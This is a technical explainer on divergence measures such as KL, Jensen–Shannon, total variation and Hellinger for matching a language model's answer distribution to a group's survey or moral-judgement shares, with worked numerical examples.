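# Divergence measures for matching a model's outputs to a group's judgements

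## What it means to match a model to a group

A divergence is a number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and it may change when they are swapped. Statisticians have worked with divergences since the 1940s, and in the 2020s researchers began using them to compare the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with those of a group of people. Members of a group disagree on much of politics and morality, so there is often no single group answer for a model to match. Researchers can instead use a divergence to measure how close the model's distribution of answers is to the group's.

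A survey question might ask how much people trust their local newspaper, with four ordered answers from "a great deal" to "not at all". The table gives invented figures for a group of people and for two models.

| Answer | Group (P) | Confident model (A) | Uniform model (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Not much | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
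| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

P is the target distribution, the shares that a model is meant to reproduce. A and U are output distributions, written Q in general. Model A favours the same answer as the group, so it would pass a test that checked only the top answer, but it gives 1% to a view that 10% of the group holds. Model U contains no information about people, but it is closer to P than A is by all the usual divergences.

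### Where a model's distribution comes from

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

Q(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the four answers carry the labels 1 to 4, and the model's logits for those labels are 4.44, 2.30, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials are about 85, 10, 4 and 1. They add up to 100, so the softmax gives distribution A. (The vocabulary holds many other tokens too; researchers commonly drop them and rescale the four labels to sum to 1.)

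The program that runs the model then samples a token, drawing it at random with these probabilities. In 100 fresh runs, model A would answer "a great deal" about 85 times. Whoever runs the model can also set a temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 2, distribution A flattens to (0.599, 0.206, 0.130, 0.065), and as the temperature nears zero, the model gives its top answer every time. An output distribution therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampling setting, and somewhat on how researchers elicit it.

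Calculating the probability of an answer longer than one token requires the chain rule. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the example of "umbrella", which a model may write as "um" followed by "brella". The probability of the word is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" given "um". Survey questions with labelled options don't need this step, because a single token identifies the chosen option.

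### Entropy

Models A and U differ most obviously in how spread out they are, and entropy measures that spread:

H(P) = −Σ P(k) log P(k)

The entropy of a distribution P is the average of −log P over answers drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer. With four possible answers, its maximum is log 4, or 1.386 nats, which is the entropy of the uniform distribution U. The group's entropy is 1.280 nats and model A's is 0.543 nats. Dividing by the maximum gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which is 0.92 for the group and 0.39 for model A.

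In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used normalised entropy to measure the diversity of values that people and models cite when they judge a personal dilemma. Mean entropy was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for the models, which relied on a narrower set of values such as autonomy and care.

A model can match a group's entropy without matching its judgements. A group with the reverse of P, (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40), has the same entropy of 1.280 nats, but most of its members distrust the newspaper. Low entropy is correct when a group agrees, and Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that high entropy may simply reflect a model's uncertainty.

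### Where the group's distribution comes from

For a survey, each respondent h has a weight w(h), and the weights sum to 1. The target P(k) is the total weight of the respondents who chose answer k. If the weights are equal, P(k) is the share of respondents who chose k. Pollsters use unequal weights because some kinds of people are harder to reach than others.

A survey might put the newspaper question to 2,000 people, only 200 of whom are under 30, although under-30s make up a fifth of the population. The young respondents answer (0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.20) and everyone else answers (0.45, 0.30, 0.175, 0.075). The unweighted shares are then about (0.43, 0.30, 0.19, 0.09). If each young respondent counts double and each older one counts eight-ninths, the shares become exactly P. Two teams with the same raw answers could therefore compare a model with slightly different targets if only one of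 them weights the answers.

Much of the research on American opinion draws on the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly selected US adults that Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has run since 2014. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the wave of late August 2026, which had 5,166 respondents. Pew bases each member's initial weight on their probability of recruitment, adjusts the weights until the panel matches benchmarks for age, education, race, party, past vote and several other traits, and then trims the most extreme weights. The margin of sampling error was 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample and 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later. The survey estimate that a model is meant to match may therefore be off by several points for a small group. Nonresponse is also a concern, because the cumulative response rate, which counts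 everyone who declined or dropped out since recruitment, was 3%, and weights can correct only for traits that have a benchmark.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 of these polls, conducted between 2017 and 2021, into OpinionQA, a dataset for testing models. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answer shares for the US public and for 60 demographic groups. One question is about the priority that the government should give to education spending for the sake of future generations. Of the respondents, 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". One of the models tested, OpenAI's long-superseded text-davinci-003, was more extreme than Model A and typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option.

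GlobalOpinionQA is the usual source for comparisons between countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled its 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. The target is the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. One question asks respondents to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The Anthropic model they studied gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The share of respondents who chose it was 41.2% in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia, so the model's probability was far below the share in all three countries.

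*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) put both datasets and 18 others into one format, using survey weights where they applied. Ten of the 45 models tested were, on average, further from the human shares than a uniform guess. Model A doing worse than model U is therefore realistic, at least for models of that date.

### Moral dilemmas and small panels of judges

Pollsters seldom ask about detailed moral cases, so researchers instead collect many people's judgements of the same case and use the share of each judgement as the target.

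The largest such collection comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Millions of participants chose between two groups of characters in a version of the trolley problem, where someone dies whatever they choose. The characters include children, doctors, criminals and dogs. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) adapts these scenarios for language models and reports that the participants came from 200 countries. However, the participants were volunteers rather than a random sample of any population, and researchers' filters change the group further. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, includes only people with between 100 and 500 responses in its analysis.

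Other collections use dilemmas from real life. *Scruples* (2020) contains 32,766 anecdotes from people who wanted to know whether they had broken a norm, with 626,714 community judgements. Russo and colleagues took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, along with 51,776 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Their target for each dilemma is the unweighted share of commenters on each side.

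When only a few people judge each case, the sample can miss a minority view entirely. In *Scruples* the median is eight judges per case. If one in ten members of the community holds a view, the chance that eight randomly chosen judges include nobody who holds it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The view's recorded share would then be zero, and a false zero can make some divergences infinite. With 32 judges, the average in the data of Russo and colleagues, the chance of missing the view falls to about 3%.

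### Distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call a model distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. Wu and Bodhwani write the same condition as an approximate equality between the model's probabilities and the human ones, for a specified question and group. They add that the human probabilities are themselves estimates.

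Sorensen and colleagues distinguish matching a model to a group from two other goals. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once, whatever share of people holds each. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a requested perspective, such as that of a political school or a culture.

On the newspaper question, an Overton-pluralistic reply would give the reasons for trust and for distrust together. A distributionally pluralistic model would pick one answer each time, and would answer "not at all" in about one run out of ten. A person who asks once sees only one draw, so the match is visible only over many runs or in the model's probabilities. This suits a model that stands in for a population, and Sorensen and colleagues have in mind uses such as trying out a survey before it goes to real respondents. They do not want it everywhere, since a customer-support system, for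 example, needs tighter control than random variation allows.

### Score, training loss and penalty

Papers on language models use divergences for several purposes, and the notation hardly changes from one to the next.

In the simplest use of a divergence measure, researchers hold the model fixed and report the gap between its output distribution and the group's as a score. Santurkar and colleagues did this with OpinionQA to probe model behaviour. They warned against treating it as a benchmark to "be indiscriminately optimized", since exactly matching US opinion might not be desirable.

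A divergence can also be the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that each update moves Q towards the group's shares, P. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models this way on survey answers from many subgroups of the US public. Their loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities. They scored the models with the Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. Jo also scored with the Wasserstein distance, but trained with cross-entropy. A claim that a method "reduces divergence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which divergence was measured and whether the model was trained on it.

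The remaining use of a divergence is as a penalty, which does not involve the group's distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgements of sample answers to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the objective as a proxy reward combined with a distance-based regulariser, a term that discourages the model from moving too far. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the usual regulariser is a KL divergence between the model in training and a reference model, often the same model at an earlier stage.

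This penalty compares the model being trained with a reference model, so a small KL figure from preference training is no evidence that the model matches anybody's opinions. The penalty is easy to confuse with a loss that pulls the model towards people's answers, because both are KL divergences inside a training objective and both kinds of training involve human preferences. Suppose the reference model answers the newspaper question with distribution A, and the reward model scores all four answers equally. The best policy is then exactly A. The penalty is zero, but the model still gives "a great deal" 45 percentage points more than its share in the group.

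The confusion is understandable, because the penalised objective does have a target distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising reward minus the KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the model's KL divergence from the reference distribution reweighted by the reward. A designer could choose the reward so that this target equals P. Otherwise, the target can reflect the group's shares only if the reference model happened to learn them in earlier training.

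The penalty also doesn't reliably preserve minority answers. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single outcome. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune its strength carefully. If it is too weak, the model can still collapse onto one answer. A very strong penalty keeps the model at the reference distribution, which is A in the newspaper example.

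## The Kullback–Leibler divergence and its two directions

Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced the KL divergence in 1951 to measure how well data can tell two hypotheses apart. For a target P and an output distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

The log ratio is positive for answers the group gives more often than the model does, and negative for answers the group gives less often. Each log ratio is weighted by P(k), so the sum is an average over answers drawn from the group. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(Q‖P), an average over answers drawn from the model. When P is fixed and training changes Q, researchers call KL(P‖Q) the forward KL and KL(Q‖P) the reverse KL.

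For the newspaper question and the confident model A, the terms are as follows (rounded, in nats):

| Answer | P | A | P log(P/A) | A log(A/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.85 | −0.302 | 0.641 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.330 | −0.110 |
| Not much | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.322 | −0.064 |
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.230 | −0.023 |
| Sum | | | 0.580 | 0.443 |

The forward KL is 0.580 and the reverse KL is 0.443. For the uniform model U the figures are only 0.106 and 0.122.

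The forward divergence also measures how much evidence each of the group's answers gives, on average, that the answers came from P rather than A. Each answer adds an average of 0.580 to the natural log of the odds in favour of P, so ten answers typically multiply the odds by e^5.8, or about 330.

### Why it is never negative

Some rows of the table are negative, so it isn't obvious that the sum can't be. The proof, known as Gibbs' inequality, starts from the fact that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = Q(k)/P(k) and averaging over the answers that somebody in the group gives, we get

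−KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [Q(k)/P(k)] ≤ Σ P(k) [Q(k)/P(k) − 1] = Σ Q(k) − 1 ≤ 0

The last sum leaves out any answer that nobody in the group gives, so it is at most 1. Equality holds throughout only if Q(k) = P(k) for every answer. The same proof works with P and Q swapped, so both directions are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise.

### Why it is not a distance

KL is not a true distance, because its value depends on the direction. The two directions differ because forward KL weights each answer by how often the group gives it, while reverse KL weights it by how often the model does. "Not at all" contributes 0.230 to the forward KL, because a tenth of the group gives that answer and the model almost never does. It has little effect on the reverse KL, where its weight is only 0.01. Most of the reverse KL comes from the answer that the model gives too often.

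KL also fails the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two points never exceed the distance through a third. The direct divergence KL(U‖A) is 1.186 nats, but going through the group's distribution P gives KL(U‖P) + KL(P‖A) = 0.122 + 0.580 = 0.702 nats. The sum of the two divergences therefore doesn't limit the direct one, so if a model is close to one group and that group is close to another, the model may still be far from the second group.

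The forward KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone in the group gives. Although a softmax never produces an exact zero, a sample of the model's answers may leave out an answer entirely. Model A, for example, has a 37% chance of never answering "not at all" in 100 runs. If that happens, the divergence calculated from those runs is infinite, although the true value is 0.580.

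The reverse KL becomes infinite in the opposite case, when the model gives an answer that has a recorded share of zero. With small panels of judges that zero may be false. If every share is positive, though, the reverse KL has a ceiling, which *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gives as log(1/min P). For the newspaper group the ceiling is log 10, or 2.303 nats. A model that always answered "a great deal" would have a reverse KL of only log(1/0.4) = 0.916, although it omits the views of 60% of the group. Its forward KL would be infinite. (Bounded measures such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence avoid these infinities.)

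### Cross-entropy, or training on one answer per person

Splitting the logarithm in the forward KL gives

KL(P‖Q) = −Σ P(k) log Q(k) − H(P)

The first term is the cross-entropy, the average of −log Q over answers drawn from P. Cross-entropy therefore equals the forward KL plus the entropy of P. For model A it is 0.580 + 1.280 = 1.860 nats. No model can get below 1.280 on this question, because that part comes from disagreement within the group. Raw cross-entropy is a poor basis for comparing questions because a score of 1.280 is perfect here but would be very bad on a question where everyone agrees.

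The group's entropy doesn't depend on the model, so whatever lowers the cross-entropy lowers the forward KL by the same amount. This is useful because cross-entropy can come straight from individual answers. Suppose that N people answer the question, and person i gives the answer yᵢ. The average loss is

−(1/N) Σᵢ log Q(yᵢ)

Ten people whose answers are distributed exactly as in P would contribute four losses of 0.163, three of 2.303, two of 3.219 and one of 4.605 under model A. Their average is again 1.860. This method doesn't require calculating the shares first, and each person needs to give only one answer. Survey weights are easy to include, since each weight simply multiplies that person's loss.

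The reverse KL doesn't have this convenience. It contains log P(k) for the answers the model gives, and one person's answer is not enough to tell what share of the group agrees with them, so the reverse KL requires estimating P beforehand.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, treat ordinary next-token training as minimising forward KL towards an implicit distribution of continuations, from which the training text is a sample. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, prove that fine-tuning on selected or weighted responses also minimises forward KL.

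The method needs enough answers to each question, or to questions similar enough for the model to generalise between them. With one answer per question, the recorded target puts probability 1 on that answer, and a large model can memorise it. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) replaced such targets with fuller ones through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the output distribution of a "teacher". Their teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that could see the correct response. With forward KL to the teacher's distribution, average accuracy on four new tasks was between 0.6 and 1.8 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model. Using reverse KL instead lowered accuracy on both tasks where they tried it. Their tasks had correct answers, so the result concerns the value of a full target distribution,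 not the matching of opinions.

### Proper scoring rules

Cross-entropy can recover a distribution from single answers because it is the average of the log loss, −log Q(y), which is a strictly proper scoring rule. Statisticians devised scoring rules to grade probability forecasts using only the outcome that occurred. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain, for example, is scored on whether it rained, since nobody can observe the 30% itself. A rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) names the log loss and the Brier score as examples of strictly proper rules. For the log loss, this follows from Gibbs' inequality, because the average loss of a forecast Q exceeds that of the true distribution P by KL(P‖Q), which is zero only when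 Q = P.

Some natural-looking scores fail the test, such as the probability a model gives to each respondent's answer, without the logarithm. Under this score, a model that matches the group exactly would average 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Model A would average 0.379, and a model that always said "a great deal" would average 0.40, the highest possible. A developer who optimised this score would train away every minority view. Accuracy on the most likely answer has the same flaw.

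The true distribution gets the best expected score under every strictly proper rule, but these rules can rank other forecasts differently. The Brier score sums the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, coded as 1 for the observed answer and 0 for the rest. On average, a forecast Q scores Σ (P(k) − Q(k))² higher, and so worse, than the true distribution P. Take a model with the distribution (0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0.01), which is nearly right except that it gives "not at all" too little probability. Its Brier excess is 0.011, compared with 0.050 for the uniform model, but its forward KL is worse, at 0.144 against 0.106. Which model is better depends on how much it matters to nearly leave out an answer that a tenth of the group gave.

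*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that, with more than two options, the log score is essentially the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning it depends only on the probability given to the answer that occurred. It also considers the infinite penalty for a confident mistake a drawback when training human forecasters, because they may become afraid of making high-confidence predictions.

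### When the model cannot represent the group

Both directions of KL are zero only at Q = P, so they have the same optimum for any model that can represent P. Their values are also nearly equal when Q is close to P. If Q is (0.41, 0.30, 0.20, 0.09), the forward KL is 0.00066 and the reverse KL is 0.00064. Zucchet and Linderman show that a student that starts close to its teacher and can match it learns in the same way under either direction.

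The two directions can lead to different choices of Q when no available Q matches the group. Consider a polarised group that answers a question on a scale from 0, strongly against, to 4, strongly in favour, with shares (0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45). Suppose the model can produce only binomial distributions, which describe the number of heads in four tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Each has either one peak or two equal neighbouring peaks, so none can have a peak at both ends of the scale.

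| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Best forward-KL fit (θ = 0.5) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Best reverse-KL fit (θ ≈ 0.027) | 0.896 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

The forward KL is smallest when θ is the group's mean answer divided by 4. This is because the part of the log probability that depends on θ is k log θ + (4 − k) log(1 − θ), and its average over the group depends on the answers only through their mean. The mean here is 2, so the best θ is 0.5, the same as if every member of the group had answered 2. The resulting model puts 87.5% of its probability on the three middle answers, which only 10% of the group gives.

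The reverse KL has two minima, at θ near 0.027 and near 0.973, both with a value of 0.701. The first reproduces the camp that is strongly against and assigns a probability of about one in two million to the opposite camp, which is 45% of the group. The even split at θ = 0.5 is the worst choice by this measure, with a reverse KL of 1.769. Training that starts slightly to one side of 0.5 ends at the minimum on that side, so the starting point determines which camp the model represents.

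Both fits are poor, but the scores do not always show this. A uniform guess over the five answers, which uses no information about the group, has a forward KL of 0.555, much better than the best forward fit's 1.571. By reverse KL, however, the reverse fit scores better than the uniform guess's 0.780, even though it leaves out half the group and has a forward KL of 6.08.

*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same difference for continuous distributions, using a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. Minimizing forward KL gives the curve the target's mean and variance, while minimizing reverse KL gives a curve that covers one peak or the other.

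The two directions give different fits in this example largely because the group is polarised. The choice of direction makes little difference for a group like the newspaper one, whose shares decline steadily from one end. Fitting a binomial with three tosses to that group gives θ = 0.333 under the forward KL and about 0.31 under the reverse KL.

Unlike a binomial, the softmax of a language model that answers with one of five labels can represent the polarised group exactly. But the same weights also have to produce the distributions for every other question. Zucchet and Linderman studied a toy version of this problem in which a student with one weight matrix had to reproduce up to thousands of target distributions from a teacher. The student matched its teacher under either direction when there were few targets, but with many targets, training by forward KL gave it higher entropy than its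 teacher. They prove that at the optimum this excess entropy equals the remaining average forward KL. Reverse KL usually lowered entropy, but raised it when there were too many targets or the targets were very spread out. In their experiments on full-size language models, reverse KL never raised average entropy.

For surveys, the proof implies that if a model is trained to convergence by forward KL but cannot match all its groups, its answers to the training questions will on average appear more divided than the groups' answers. In the binomial example, the forward fit is also more divided than the group, with an entropy of 1.41 nats compared with 1.05. The reverse fit's entropy is 0.35 nats.

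### The gradients

Even if a model can represent P, training may stop before it gets there, so the route matters as well as the destination. Training adjusts each logit z_j against the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises. A negative gradient therefore means that the next step raises the logit. Under a softmax, raising z_j changes each probability Q_i at the rate Q_i(1 − Q_j) if i = j and −Q_i Q_j otherwise. Substituting these rates into the two divergences gives

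Forward: ∂KL(P‖Q)/∂z_j = Q_j − P_j

Reverse: ∂KL(Q‖P)/∂z_j = Q_j [log(Q_j/P_j) − KL(Q‖P)]

The forward gradient is the model's probability minus the group's share for each answer. For model A it is (0.45, −0.20, −0.16, −0.09), and the reverse gradient is (0.264, −0.154, −0.082, −0.027). Gradient descent on either divergence lowers "a great deal" and raises the other three answers, but the forward gradient for "not at all" is more than three times as large as the reverse gradient.

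The factor Q_j in front of the reverse gradient causes this difference, and its effect grows as the model's probability for an answer falls further below the group's. Suppose that a fifth of the group gives an answer to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001, and that the model has the other answers in the right proportions. The forward gradient is 0.001 − 0.2 = −0.199. For the reverse gradient, log(0.001/0.2) is −5.298 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.217, which gives 0.001 × (−5.298 − 0.217) = −0.0055. The log ratio is large, but the factor of 0.001 makes the reverse gradient 36 times smaller in magnitude than the forward one.

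The gap accumulates over training. With two possible answers, the same starting point and a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that multiplies each gradient), the neglected answer reaches a probability of 0.1 in about 140 steps under forward KL and about 1,200 under reverse KL.

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, found this effect in language models. They gave a teacher model a document that listed 64 keys, each with a random code, and trained a copy that had never seen the document to match the teacher's token probabilities. In the easiest setting they plotted, the forward-KL runs levelled off within 100 steps, while the reverse-KL runs were still improving at step 400. They then drew the codes from larger alphabets, which made each correct symbol less likely under the untrained copy. With forward KL, the copy still learned the codes almost perfectly, but with reverse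 KL it increasingly failed to. It made little difference whether the training text came from the teacher or the copy. A view that a model almost never expresses is in the same position as a symbol that the copy had no reason to expect, although a random code is not an opinion.

The imbalance reverses when the model gives an answer too often. If the model's probability is 0.2 and the group's share is 0.001, the forward gradient is 0.199 and the reverse gradient is 0.883, more than four times as large. In *ToDi*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues summarise the pattern as forward KL boosting underestimated tokens and reverse KL suppressing overestimated ones, and they combine the two for that reason.

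### "Mode-covering" and "mode-seeking"

Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives the older names "inclusive" and "exclusive", and calls forward KL "zero-avoiding" because a model has to give some probability to everything that occurs in the data.

"Mode-seeking" describes the reverse fit of the polarised group well, but "mode-covering" describes the forward fit only in a weak sense. The forward fit gives each camp a probability of 6.25% instead of 45%, and it peaks at the answer that 2% of the group holds. "Zero-avoiding" is more accurate, since it means only that no view held in the group gets zero probability.

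Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, reject both labels for language models. The labels come from examples that fit a continuous, single-peaked curve to several peaks, but a softmax over a vocabulary is discrete and can have several peaks. They prove that the gradients of both KL directions vanish only when Q equals P. In their toy experiments, both directions reached the target after 200 rounds of training, whatever its shape. With two real models, both now long outdated, neither direction was consistently better. A small GPT-2 student scored slightly higher with forward KL on one test of overlap with reference answers, while a TinyLLaMA student did better with reverse KL.

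They also found that early in training, forward KL fits the head of the distribution (the most likely answers), while reverse KL fits the tail. This is compatible with the finding that reverse KL neglects rare answers, because reverse KL quickly corrects a rare answer that the model gives too often but is slow to correct one that the model has almost stopped giving.

*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the proof by Wu and colleagues describes an endpoint that real training seldom reaches, because it assumes exact optimisation and a student with enough capacity, conditions that rarely hold for language models. Tajwar and colleagues also show that if training stops early, something like mode-seeking can occur even when the model can represent the target.

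Suppose that a polarised group is 45% in favour, 45% against and 10% undecided, and that the model starts with probabilities of 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69 for these positions. The forward gradients for the two camps are −0.15 and −0.44, so the camp against, which the model has almost ignored, gets the larger update. The reverse gradients are −0.47 and −0.05, so the update for the camp in favour is more than nine times as large. If a developer using the reverse divergence stopped training early, the model's outputs would mostly reflect the camp in favour, even though the optimum gives both camps equal shares.

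The labels therefore describe reasonably well how each direction compromises when the model is too limited or training is too short, but they don't describe the optimum of a flexible model. They carry over even less well to preference training with a KL penalty. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that diversity there depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference model's probabilities.

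## Jensen–Shannon, total variation and other bounded measures

Both directions of KL can become infinite. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which Lin (1991) introduced in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. This average is the midpoint distribution, M(k) = [P(k) + Q(k)]/2, and the divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

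For the newspaper question and the confident model A, the terms in nats are:

| Answer | P | A | M | P log(P/M) | A log(A/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.625 | −0.179 | 0.261 |
| A fair amount | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.200 | 0.122 | −0.069 |
| Not much | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.102 | −0.044 |
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.060 | −0.017 |
| Sum | | | | 0.105 | 0.131 |

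The average of the two sums is 0.118 nats. Researchers often give JS in bits, using base-2 logarithms. Dividing a value in nats by log 2 = 0.693 converts it to bits, so model A's divergence is 0.170 bits and the uniform model U's is 0.040 bits.

Swapping P and Q leaves M unchanged, so JS is symmetric. M(k) is at least half of P(k), so the ratio P(k)/M(k) is at most 2 and KL(P‖M) is at most one bit. The same holds for Q, so JS never exceeds one bit, and it reaches one bit only when the two distributions have no answer in common. A model that always answered "a great deal" would have a JS divergence of 0.396 bits. JS is also safer than KL with small samples. If 100 runs of model A gave (0.86, 0.10, 0.04, 0), JS would rise only from 0.170 to 0.192 bits.

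### The information in one answer

JS can also be written in terms of entropy, as H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q). *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for the information-theory library dit, explains it with two urns of coloured balls. If somebody picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, JS is the information that the ball's colour gives about which urn it came from.

In the newspaper example, one urn holds the group's answers and the other holds model A's. Before the draw, there is one bit of uncertainty about the source. If the answer is "not at all", the chance that it came from the group is 0.10/0.11, or 91%. If it is "a great deal", the chance is 0.40/1.25, or 32%. On average, an answer removes 0.170 bits of this uncertainty for model A and 0.040 bits for model U.

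### Divergence or distance

JS fails the triangle inequality, as KL does. The direct divergence between U and A is 0.309 bits, but the route through the group's distribution P adds up to 0.040 + 0.170 = 0.210 bits. The square roots of these divergences do satisfy the inequality, since the direct distance is 0.56 and the route through P is 0.20 + 0.41 = 0.61. Endres and Schindelin (2003) proved in *A new metric for probability distributions* that this always holds, which makes the square root a true distance, called the JS distance. If a model is within 0.1 of one group in JS distance, and that group is within 0.1 of another, then the model is within 0.2 of the second group.

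Researchers use "JSD" for both the divergence and its square root, and some use natural logarithms while others use base 2. A paper could therefore report model A's gap from the group as 0.118, 0.170, 0.344 or 0.413. The *jensenshannon* function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, returns the square root and uses natural logarithms by default, so it would give 0.344.

Any of these conventions is acceptable, but figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of the opinions that reward models favour, uses the JS distance for unordered answers and notes in a footnote that the divergence is more common. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses the divergence to compare models' and humans' answers to a security survey. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian public opinion, reports both the divergence and the Hellinger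 distance.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Total variation is ½(0.45 + 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.09) = 0.45 for model A and 0.20 for model U. Turning A into P would require moving 45% of the probability from one answer to another. The remaining 55% is the overlap, Σ min(P(k), Q(k)), so overlap and total variation always sum to 1.

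Total variation is also the largest gap between the model's and the group's probabilities for any set of answers. If it is 0.05, the model's probability for "trusts the newspaper at least a fair amount", or for any other combination of answers, is within five percentage points of the group's. In the urn game, total variation determines how often the best strategy is right. For model A, that strategy is to guess "model A" after "a great deal" and "group" after any other answer, which is right in ½(1 + 0.45), or 72.5%, of rounds.

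The main weakness of total variation for opinion data is that it ignores which answers the errors fall on. Suppose a group's answers are split (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10), where the last share is "not at all". One model might answer (0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0), which moves the whole "not at all" minority to the most popular answer. Another might answer (0.30, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10), which swaps the shares of the two most popular answers. Both have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the group. JS is about five times larger for the first model, at 0.054 bits compared with 0.010 for the second. Forward KL is infinite for the first and 0.029 nats for the second.

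The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, which also gives more weight to differences between small ones. Its square is

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(k) − √Q(k))² = 1 − Σ √(P(k)Q(k))

The distance runs from 0 to 1 and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is 0.350 for model A and 0.168 for model U.

### The f-divergence family

All these measures come from one formula. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0, apply it to the ratio of the two probabilities for each answer, and average the results over the model's answers:

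D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(k) f(P(k)/Q(k))

The result is an f-divergence. The table gives each measure's function and its values for the two models, in nats if the measure uses a logarithm. It includes the chi-squared divergence, Σ (P(k) − Q(k))²/Q(k), which *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* reports as a second measure.

| Measure | f(t) | Model A | Model U | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
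| Forward KL | t log t | 0.580 | 0.106 | none |
| Reverse KL | −log t | 0.443 | 0.122 | none |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 2.088 | 0.200 | none |
| JS | ½[t log t − (t + 1) log((t + 1)/2)] | 0.118 | 0.028 | 0.693 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | 0.123 | 0.028 | 1 |
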